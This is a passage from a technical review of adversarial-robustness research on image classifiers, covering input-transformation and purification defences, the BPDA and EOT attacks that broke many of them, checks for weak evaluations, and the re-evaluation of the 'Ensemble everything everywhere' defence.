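Single networks hold the first five places on that leaderboard. Only three of its 99 entries are noted as combining several networks: MixedNUTS in sixth place, adaptive smoothing in eighth, and an older ensemble of three ResNet-50s in 71st, with a robust accuracy of 51.56%.

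## Evaluating input transformations and votes over transformed copies

An input-transformation defence crops, compresses, denoises or randomly alters an image before classifying it, to try to destroy the attacker's change while keeping the subject recognisable. Some of these defences classify one altered copy, while others use the same network to classify many copies and then average the outputs or take a vote. Most of the high accuracies first reported for these defences were measured against attacks that ignored the transformation or couldn't get a useful gradient through it. When other researchers attacked the whole system, accuracy usually fell sharply, often to nearly zero.

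### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five methods on ImageNet:

- **Cropping.** Take 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarge each to full size and average the predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** Round every colour value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression**, at quality 75 out of 100.
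- **Total variation minimisation.** Drop a random half of the pixel values, then rebuild the smoothest image that roughly fits the rest.
- **Quilting.** Rebuild the image from 5 × 5 patches, choosing similar ones from a database of a million patches of unaltered training images.

They measured the attacker's changes by relative L2 distance, averaged over the N test images:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

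This fixes an average instead of a limit for each image and allows larger changes to brighter images, so it isn't a perturbation budget in the usual sense. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, a relative distance of 0.06 on a 224 × 224 image is an L2 change of about 11.6, almost four times the common ImageNet budget of 3.0. A relative distance of 0.01 is about 1.9.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. A ResNet-50 retrained on quilted images had at least 64.1% accuracy at a distance of 0.06 under four attacks aimed at an ordinary ResNet-50. When the attacker had the retrained network's weights but didn't know about the quilting, the lowest accuracy was 30.5%. The highest accuracies, between 70% and 72%, came from averaging crops, quilted images and smoothed images on an Inception-v4 network, again with images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50.

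Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, meaning that an attacker can't compute a gradient through it. Attackers have a standard technique for getting around each property.

### BPDA: getting a gradient through the transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Write g for the transformation and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). The attack runs as follows:

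1. Pass the current image through g and f, exactly as the defence would, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through f to find how the loss changes with the transformed image g(x).
3. At g, use the derivative of a smooth stand-in instead of the true derivative.
4. Take a PGD step on the original image, project back into the allowed region and repeat.

Most of these transformations return something close to the original image, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. The gradient then passes straight through:

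∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Rounding pixel values to eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) turns 0.47 into 3/7, or 0.43. Raising the pixel to 0.48 doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD can't use this pixel. An attacker who replaces the rounding with the identity when computing the gradient finds that a value higher than 0.43 would raise the loss, and keeps increasing the original pixel. Just past 0.50, the rounded value jumps to 4/7, or 0.57. A change of 0.031 to the original pixel, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget, therefore changes the network's input by 0.14.

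The stand-in must replace g only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker against some defences and useless against others. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

### EOT: averaging over the randomness

If the defence draws a random transformation t each time, a gradient computed for one draw may be little help against the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, raises the average loss over all draws instead. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients, which the attacker estimates from k samples:

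∇ₓ E_t[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

At every PGD step, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes a gradient through each and moves in the direction of the average gradient. The random error in this average is proportional to 1/√k, so it is about a sixth as large with 40 draws as with one. If the transformation is non-differentiable as well as random, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each gradient.

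Athalye and colleagues needed only EOT for cropping, and only BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. For total variation minimisation and quilting, they used both. The strongest of the five defences had kept over 60% accuracy at a relative L2 distance of 0.01, and their attack reduced it to 0%. (That distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.005 per value, as in their results table. Their text gives 0.05, which seems to be a slip.)

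Another ImageNet defence resized each image at random to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then padded it with zeros at a random position to 331 × 331, giving about 12,500 possible combinations. Its developers had attacked a small fixed set of these and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a random sample of the combinations at each step. The results below include two other defences from the same study. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to move the image to a more probable one nearby.

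| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Originally reported | After BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the five transformations | ImageNet | relative L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

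The 32.8% figure covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Athalye and colleagues applied a strict rule to this defence, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. The choice of rule affects the results for any random defence. If an altered image fools the classifier on half of all draws, the expected accuracy on that image is 50%. The attack has about a 0.1% chance of counting as successful under the ten-draw rule, but a 97% chance under a rule that requires only one error in five draws. A paper that tests a random defence therefore needs to state its rule along with the budget.

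### ME-Net and the missing average

ME-Net (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is a good test of whether BPDA is enough on its own, because its developers knew about the attack and used it. ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image with a method that assumes the image has a simple overall structure. The network is trained on ten masked and reconstructed versions of each image. At test time it classifies only one, so it doesn't take a vote.

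Their own CIFAR-10 results show how much an attacker gains from knowing the transformation. All three figures below are for ME-Net without adversarial training, keeping 80% to 100% of the pixels, under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A separately trained copy of the network | 91.3% |
| The network's weights, but not the transformation | 82.9% |
| Both, using BPDA | 26.8% |

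Keeping only 40% to 60% of the pixels worked better, with 40.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps of BPDA. A ResNet-18 that also used adversarial training reached 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, but both were weaker than plain BPDA, which is usually a sign that an adaptive attack is flawed.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that none of these gradients averaged over the random masks. They tested a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method, again at 8/255:

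| Training | BPDA, 200 steps | BPDA with EOT over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 32% |

The same ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone has over 40% robust accuracy, so adding ME-Net lowered its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training, PGD with BPDA but no averaging, was too weak to produce the worst-case images needed for training.

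ME-Net did have some effect. With the transformation removed, direct attacks on its network trained without adversarial examples could not reduce accuracy below 10%, whereas a standard network's accuracy falls to zero. Training on masked images seems to make the network itself slightly more robust, but deleting and reconstructing pixels at test time may add very little.

### Votes over many copies

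Taking many copies reduces the random errors of a single draw, but it also lowers clean accuracy, because some transformations push even unaltered images into the wrong class. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, tried to recover some of that loss. They made 100 random copies of each MNIST image and 50 of each CIFAR-10 image, ran them through the network and recorded the distribution of probabilities for each class. They then trained a second, small classifier to predict the correct label from these distributions, using only unaltered images.

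For example, if 60 copies of a six are labeled five and 40 are labeled six, a majority vote returns five. If unaltered sixes often produce this spread of probabilities, the second classifier can learn to return six. The best version on MNIST beat voting by 1.7 percentage points on unaltered images and 5.9 on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 6.4 and 3.6 points.

Kou and colleagues scored unaltered images only where the original network had been right, and attacked images only where the attack had fooled it, so their scores are not robust accuracies. Under this scoring, an undefended network always gets 100% on the unaltered images and 0% on the attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 with random resizing and padding, the vote correctly classified 56.0% of the images attacked with iterated FGSM, and the learned classifier 61.3%. That attack had fooled the network on every image, and the network's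 clean accuracy was 95.7%, so these scores correspond to ordinary accuracies of about 54% and 59%.

The attacks also targeted the undefended network, so they tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Kou and colleagues used some knowledge of the attacks in the defence, tuning the transformation separately for each one. On CIFAR-10, for instance, they added random noise of up to 40 brightness steps against iterated FGSM but only 7 against DeepFool.

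They ran one attack on the complete system, Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label. It needed larger changes to fool the vote than to fool the plain network, and still larger changes to fool the learned classifier. This is weak evidence, because Boundary Attack searches by checking whether small moves change the label, and randomness in the labels disrupts that search.

Kou and colleagues left a white-box attack with EOT to future work, partly because each prediction already needs 50 to 100 copies. The amount of computation is manageable, though. Fifty PGD steps with 50 copies each take 2,500 gradient computations per image, not far above the 1,900 that AutoAttack uses on an image that stays correctly classified. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes longer.

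Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of attack on Mixup Inference on CIFAR-10. The defence averages the logits of 15 copies, each a blend of 60% test image and 40% another image. Without the defence, the underlying network had 42.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. With it, accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the blending and about 57% under the developers' adaptive attack, which ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each step's gradient through all the blended copies, which lowered accuracy to 43.9% and reduced the defence's gain from about 15 points to 1.4. They didn't try repeated attacks, which might have removed the remaining gain.

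*Stochastic Security*, a 2020 paper on purifying images with an energy-based model, argues that evaluators of random defences should test the average prediction over many random copies of an image rather than a single one. It points out that both attackers and defenders typically used only 10 to 30 draws. With so few, an attack can get credit for fooling the defence on an image that the average over many draws would have classified correctly. Evaluators can check each adversarial image again with many new draws, which keeps an unlucky set of draws from counting against the defence without weakening the attack.

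### A barrage of random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies many different transformations in random order with random settings. Its developers reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of earlier defences. Their attack looked thorough because it used both BPDA and EOT.

The weak point was the stand-in. BaRT's developers had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used its gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and compared this with other ways of getting a gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT:

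| How the attacker gets the gradient | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned imitation of the transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient where one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The learned approximation worked less well than ignoring the transformations when computing gradients. Each of its output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The attack also chained several approximations together, and one bad gradient can spoil the result for the whole chain. A paper that uses BPDA should therefore describe the approximation and report how well it worked.

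Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this type. They used only differentiable transformations, tuned their settings by automated search and averaged the probabilities over many copies. They also developed a stronger attack, with a different loss and optimiser chosen to cope with noisy gradients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Imagenette, L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
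| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack was the weakest of the three attacks on both datasets, even with EOT added. One likely reason is that its two APGD attacks shorten their steps when the loss stops rising, and randomness in the loss can trigger this too early. On Imagenette, a paper relying on AutoAttack would have overstated the defence's accuracy by at least 79 points.

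The Imagenette budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so we can't infer from the 6.3% how the defence would do at 4/255. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the defence kept almost 30% accuracy, well above zero but well below the 44% of the 2018 network trained against PGD. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) is more favourable to BaRT, calling it one of the few defences that still shows robustness under tailored attacks, but the CIFAR-10 accuracy it cites, 29%, is no higher than the earlier result.

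### Where the robustness of a transformation ensemble comes from

If one transformation gives little protection, a large collection might give more. One published ensemble has a separate network trained for each of 72 transformations and combines their outputs by voting, averaging or random choice. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) set out to separate the effect of the transformations from the effect of having many networks.

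They divided the transformations into two groups. An attacker can undo a shift, flip or rotation exactly. Compression, blurring, added noise and most of the others lose information and can't be undone. For the reversible group, they designed two attacks:

- **Attack the weakest member.** On 100 sample images, find the network whose adversarial examples fool the most other members. Then transform each test image for that network, attack it and reverse the transformation.
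- **Combine the changes.** Attack every member separately, reverse each transformation and merge the resulting changes into one, within a limit on how different the image may look.

Reversible transformations gave little protection. On average, about 60% of the adversarial examples PGD made for one ensemble member also fooled another, and attacking a single member lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64%. This makes sense because a network trained on flipped images learns from the same visual information as one trained on the originals.

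Ensembles built from irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy under PGD, and adding more networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations, not the size of the ensemble.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. They couldn't project the changes back through the irreversible transformations, so for that group they only attacked individual members and checked whether the results transferred to the ensemble. BPDA was designed to solve this problem, so some of the extra robustness may come from the weaker attack, as it did with rounding and JPEG compression.

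### Purification with generative models

Purification uses a model of natural images to replace a suspicious image with a cleaner one. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early versions. Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect search would return unchanged. In practice the search was imperfect, and the BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images.

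More recent purifiers use diffusion models. DiffPure, from 2022, adds a limited amount of random noise to the image, enough to mask much of the attacker's change, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. An ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure combines all the obstacles, because the process is random and takes dozens of steps, and computing its full gradient in the usual way needs too much memory.

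DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255. Their evaluation was adaptive, using AutoAttack with a special method for computing gradients through the denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a stronger attack that lowered the figure to 46.88%. The best comparable networks without diffusion scored about 65%, which is below DiffPure's original figure but some 18 points above the revised one.

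Two other papers reached similar conclusions about the original test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found PGD more effective than AutoAttack when the attacker computes gradients through a substitute for the denoising process, which agrees with Sitawarin and colleagues' results on random transformations. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier adaptive attacks on DiffPure insufficient and built a stronger one before proposing its own purifier. Because this attack is so slow, the evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 images, and it was repeated three times. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin for a sample of that size is about 4 points either way, and repeating the attack on the same images doesn't reduce this sampling error.

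*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) again lists the randomness of diffusion models as a possible source of gradient masking. When a purification paper reports only AutoAttack results, even with EOT, its robust accuracy is best read as a loose upper limit.

In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) purify images without a trained generator. They fit a tensor network, a compact mathematical description, to each image separately. The method first shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels and fits the small version. It then enlarges the result and refits it at increasing resolutions, with an extra term in the objective meant to stop the attacker's change from returning. Lin and colleagues report average robust accuracy 26.45% higher than adversarial training across norms, and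 9.39% higher than other purifiers across several attacks.

They start with a small image because averaging makes the attacker's change look more like ordinary random noise, which tensor networks remove well. In their test on 512 ImageNet images, the changes did become more noise-like as the images shrank. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can shift all the pixels in each block in the same direction, and averaging does not weaken such a change.

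They also argue that the method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters, but this property made earlier defences look better than they were. The method solves an optimisation problem for every image, so it falls outside RobustBench's rules. Its output should closely resemble its input, so BPDA with the identity is an obvious first test, followed by an attack through the fitting process. The headline gains are averages across norms, attacks and datasets, and don't show how the method performs against an attacker who targets the fitting process.

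### Attackers who do not know the transformation

Defenders can reply that real attackers often don't have white-box access. Athalye and colleagues partly concede this. After corresponding with the developers of the quilting defence, they noted that it may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) assumes that the attacker has access to the network but not to the transformation, which is hidden in obfuscated logic protected by a key. Different preprocessing functions can have different keys. Without the key, the attacker can neither compute gradients through the transformation nor submit images to it.

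Assuming that an attacker doesn't know the transformation is different from assuming that they don't know a secret key. An attacker can guess the transformation, because there are only so many common ways to resize, crop or compress an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument about malware detectors, where attackers can often estimate the preprocessing well enough for their attacks to transfer. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key instead. A long random key is much harder to guess, and a white-box evaluation can keep it secret as long as the attacker is given the full method.

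An attacker without the key may still be able to submit images and read the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) explains that a random transformation changes the loss that such an attacker observes, which can mislead the search. But it may also change the label of an unaltered image. Distorting only the reported scores, instead of the image, keeps the label but doesn't affect an attacker who can compute the scores directly.

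An accuracy measured while the transformation is hidden from the attacker can be valid for a service that keeps it hidden, but it assumes a different threat model from the accuracies on RobustBench. ME-Net's accuracy differed by 56 percentage points between an attacker who had only the network's weights and one who also knew the transformation. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst defences in many tables.

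### Adding transformations to adversarially trained models

The other reply is that randomness might help a network that is already robust. Under stronger attacks, however, adversarial training was less accurate with ME-Net or thermometer encoding than alone. In earlier tests, ME-Net had appeared to add almost 8 points, and adversarial training with thermometer encoding had reached 80% accuracy. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no improvement.

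A transformation can even make the classifier behind it less robust. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that an attacker can use the preprocessing model to amplify the adversarial perturbation, so the classifier receives a noisier image than the attacker submitted. It proposes training the preprocessing model on attacks against the complete system.

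Sitawarin and colleagues tried the same idea with random transformations, training on examples from their own stronger attack. In the abstract, they report a large gain in robustness over the same defence without adversarial training. But in the introduction, they say that the attack was still too weak to make this training effective, and that the more promising CIFAR-10 results remained behind those of ordinary adversarial training.

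Choosing at random among several adversarially trained networks has worked better, with gains of about three points under an attack designed for it. Votes over copies with added Gaussian noise can also have a mathematical guarantee. Among the other transformations, Mixup Inference keeps the largest gain under a strong adaptive attack, but that gain is 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from sampling error without an image-by-image comparison.

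## Checking whether a reported gain is real

Many of the gains reported for ensembles and input transformations disappeared only when someone outside the original team wrote a better attack. Developers can often detect a weak attack sooner by comparing results from their own tests. Four of the five checks described here come from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, who based it on mistakes in published evaluations. The fifth tests whether an attack can find adversarial examples that the evaluator has planted.

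A failed check shows that the attack is weak, so the accuracy measured with it is unreliable, though the defence itself may still work. Passing every check is only limited evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every check on their list, and they note that the networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest then known, fail at least one.

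### Comparing one attack with another

As the perturbation budget grows, accuracy should fall steadily to zero. If it levels off above zero or rises at any point, the attack has failed on some images. At L∞ 0.5, a ten-class model can do no better than chance, and at L∞ 1 the attacker can swap any image for any other. A failed attack may be apparent at much smaller budgets, since changes of 0.2 already make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a median robust distance above that is impossible.

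The evaluator can check whether an attack has enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether accuracy falls further. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, an attack that changes pixels by one brightness level per step generally settles within 100 to 1,000 steps, although the attack on one defence needed a million. A many-step attack should also lower accuracy more than a one-step attack. If the defence is random, the evaluator should first fix the random draw and attack that single version. An attack that fails even then has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

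Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, both on average and on nearly every image. RobustBench's warning column relies on a version of this check. If only a gradient-free attack can break certain images, what those images have in common may show why the gradient-based attacks failed. Random noise is a crude gradient-free attack, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. Passing this check is only mildly reassuring, because MeanSparse passed it and still lost its gain, and defences that use randomness disrupt gradient-free attacks too.

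Adversarial examples made on a simpler version of the model should fool the full model less often than examples made on the full model itself. The simpler version is usually the same network without the new component, trained on the same images. Examples that fool it with high confidence, or that fool several such models at once, tend to transfer best. If the transferred examples fool the full model more often than the direct attack does, the new component is hiding adversarial examples from the direct attack without removing them, as the added block did in the neural ODE entry on RobustBench. If the simpler version has no real defence left, the attack on it should succeed almost every time.

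### A unit test for the attack

These comparisons work only if the second attack is good enough to expose the first. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid this problem with a unit test, the programmer's term for a small test whose correct result is known in advance. For each test image, the evaluator:

1. makes random altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge;
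2. runs them all through the network and records the values that reach its last layer;
3. trains a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner copies and one for the edge copies;
4. runs the original attack on this modified network.

Every edge copy is an adversarial example for the new network, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from the original. If the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips that image. The other layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hides gradients from the attack still does. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since very large logits alone can make an attack fail.

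The score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the edge copies makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with the random changes.

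The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The evaluation of one of the two not yet broken scored 0.04 on the test. The defence's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values using running averages, were still updating those averages during the attack, so the network kept changing. Freezing the averages and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

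The other newly broken defence rejects images that a detector flags. The test has two versions for such defences, one requiring the attack to find a planted example that the detector does not flag and the other requiring one that it does. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

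Two flawed evaluations passed the unit test. The test was too easy for one of them, because random changes succeeded on more than 75% of the images. The other used a working attack but gave it the model's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes pushed it to the right answer. The unit test cannot catch this mistake, because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. Counting every clean error as a failure, as the definition of robust accuracy requires, would have kept these images from counting as successes for the model.

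Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. The accuracies they measured may therefore still be too high.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, without any adversarial training. That would have placed its model third on RobustBench.

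The defence makes copies of each 32 × 32 image, shrinks them to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and enlarges them back to full size. It adds random noise to the original and the three copies, shifts them by up to three pixels, and slightly alters their contrast and colour. The network receives all four versions as one input with 12 colour channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small, constant movements of the human eye.

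The defense treats the layers of one network as an ensemble by training a small linear classifier on each layer's output, which gives dozens of predictions. In experiments, changes designed to fool the last layer mostly left the early and middle layers' predictions intact, and attacks on early or middle layers likewise mostly affected the layers near their target. Fooling the whole network should therefore be harder than fooling only its final output.

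**CrossMax.** This rule combines the layers' logits. It takes its inspiration from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The rule has three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract its largest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest remaining value. The class with the highest result wins.

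The released code uses k = 3. In this invented example, five layers classify an altered picture of a cat, and the attack has badly fooled the last one. Each cell gives the values for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −3 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 5, 3, 2 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
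| D | 6, 2, 0 | 0, −4, −6 | 0, −4, −4 |
| E | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −9 |
| Combined | sum: 19, 21, 4 | – | third highest: 0, −2, −3 |

Summing the logits gives "dog", because layer E's 12 outweighs the other four layers. CrossMax gives "cat", as a majority vote would.

The same example shows why the rule is hard to attack with gradients. The dog score of −2 comes from layer C alone, so small changes to the logits of layers D and E don't change any of the three scores. If the attack raises layer C's value for dog above −1, layer B becomes the third highest, and raising layer C's value further doesn't change the dog score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching, which they describe as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. The switching also masks gradients, much as k-Winners-Take-All does.

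The rule is also weak when k is small and the network has many layers. Any class that three layers rank first gets a score of exactly 0, the highest possible, so an attacker who gets three layers out of dozens to rank a wrong class first can tie that class with the correct one.

### What the 72% measured

The 72% is the accuracy of three separately trained networks combined, each with its own layer ensemble. The table shows how accuracy rose as the parts were added, measured on 128 test images with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences.

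| System | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack's count after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| With the layer ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three layer ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |

The reported figures seem to come from running the attacked images through the network again with new random draws. AutoAttack's own count, which drops an image as soon as either attack fools the model, is lower in every row, and by that count the adversarially trained version does not beat the leaderboard's 73.71%. Even the reported 78.13% is not clearly ahead, because the sampling margin with 128 images is about eight points either way.

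The networks in this table started from weights trained on ImageNet, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the defence as using no extra data. They also trained a smaller network from scratch, which reached 64.06% accuracy on 1,024 images, or 44.53% using AutoAttack's counting method.

### Five attacks on the released code

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. The code produces a simpler system than the one behind the 72%. Its clean accuracy was 88.9%. These are the results from their corrected version of February 2025, averaged over ten runs:

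| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Images made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| With further changes | 11.3% |

For the third row, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' logits, attacked that version and gave the resulting images to the full defence. The fourth row adds EOT over the random noise and shifts. None of this required a new technique. The final accuracy of 11.3% is close to chance and far below the 44% that the 2018 network trained against PGD achieved. The sampling margin of about six points either way is much too small to explain a 50-point fall.

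Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image. With the randomness switched on, the surface was covered in spikes that would trap a gradient attack. Fixing the random draw made the surface smooth but left a dip where an attack could still get stuck. Averaging many draws removed most of the spikes. Both the plots and the accuracy table indicate that randomness and CrossMax each obstructed the attack.

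The five checks would have raised the alarm before anyone wrote the final attack:

| Check | Sound result | Result for this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | accuracy falls to zero | no obvious fault; at 64/255, AutoAttack could turn a bicycle into a snake |
| More steps | no further fall | 500-step PGD beat AutoAttack by about eight points |
| Gradient-free attack | weaker than gradient attacks | of little use, because the defence is random |
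| Transfer from a simpler version | weaker than a direct attack | stronger by 21 points |
| Unit test | at least 95% | 60% |

The original attack missed planted adversarial examples on 40% of the images, so it was clearly unfit to measure this defence.

A model can produce recognisable pictures under attack without being robust. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank grey image and changed it to raise the score of a class, a recognisable object of that class appeared. Many robust networks behave this way, while attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something like noise. The pictures therefore seemed to support the claim of robustness, and they suggested that gradients through the model were useful. But Zhang and colleagues found almost no robustness in a model that produces such pictures. An attack can make large changes that are meaningful and still fail to find small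 changes that cause errors.

### An error in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported even lower accuracies, about 4% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on CIFAR-100. Those figures were wrong because the attack had exceeded its budget.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes writing a separate implementation that tracked the size of every change, and being unable to reproduce the results. The reason turned out to be in the attackers' private code, which ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output, so the code measured changes from that output instead of from the original image.

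For example, a pixel with value 100 could rise to 108 in the first round. The second round treated 108 as the original value and allowed 116, and by the twentieth the pixel could have reached the maximum of 255. In Fort's rerun, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. The limit after 20 rounds was 160/255, and one image Fort shows had visibly changed, by 83/255. The re-evaluation's first author confirmed the mistake on 10 December 2024, and its senior author acknowledged it publicly two days later.

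Unlike most errors in this literature, which make a defence look too strong, this one made a weak defence look slightly weaker. The attack exceeded its budget, and accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy only when the attack stays within budget.

For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues checked the attack's output with a separate script. A check inside each PGD round would not have caught the error, because every round stayed within the limit it was given. A separate script should load the original images from the dataset, compare them with the saved adversarial images, and confirm that no value has moved by more than ε or left the range from 0 to 1. It can then classify the saved images with the complete defence, using new random draws.

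### What the re-evaluation left untested

Zhang and colleagues attacked only models that the released code could train. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the models or training code for their stronger versions, including those that were larger, trained for longer or adversarially trained, so nobody has directly confirmed or refuted the 78% figure. There is good reason to doubt it, because it came from the same AutoAttack evaluation that overstated the released version's accuracy by 50 points. Adversarial training could still have given the models that used it some real robustness, although it consisted of only a few passes with one-step attacks.

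Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, under attacks limited to 8/255. The note gives few details of these attacks, so the figure is a loose upper limit. It is less than half the 48% first reported for the combined system on that dataset.

Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. A lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of possible labels and mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. Two selected images and a restricted list of answers cannot show how often attacks also mislead people. The larger labelling study on CIFAR-10 found this in only a small share of images, too few to explain most of the failures of a model that scores 11.3%.

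### Four versions of one defence

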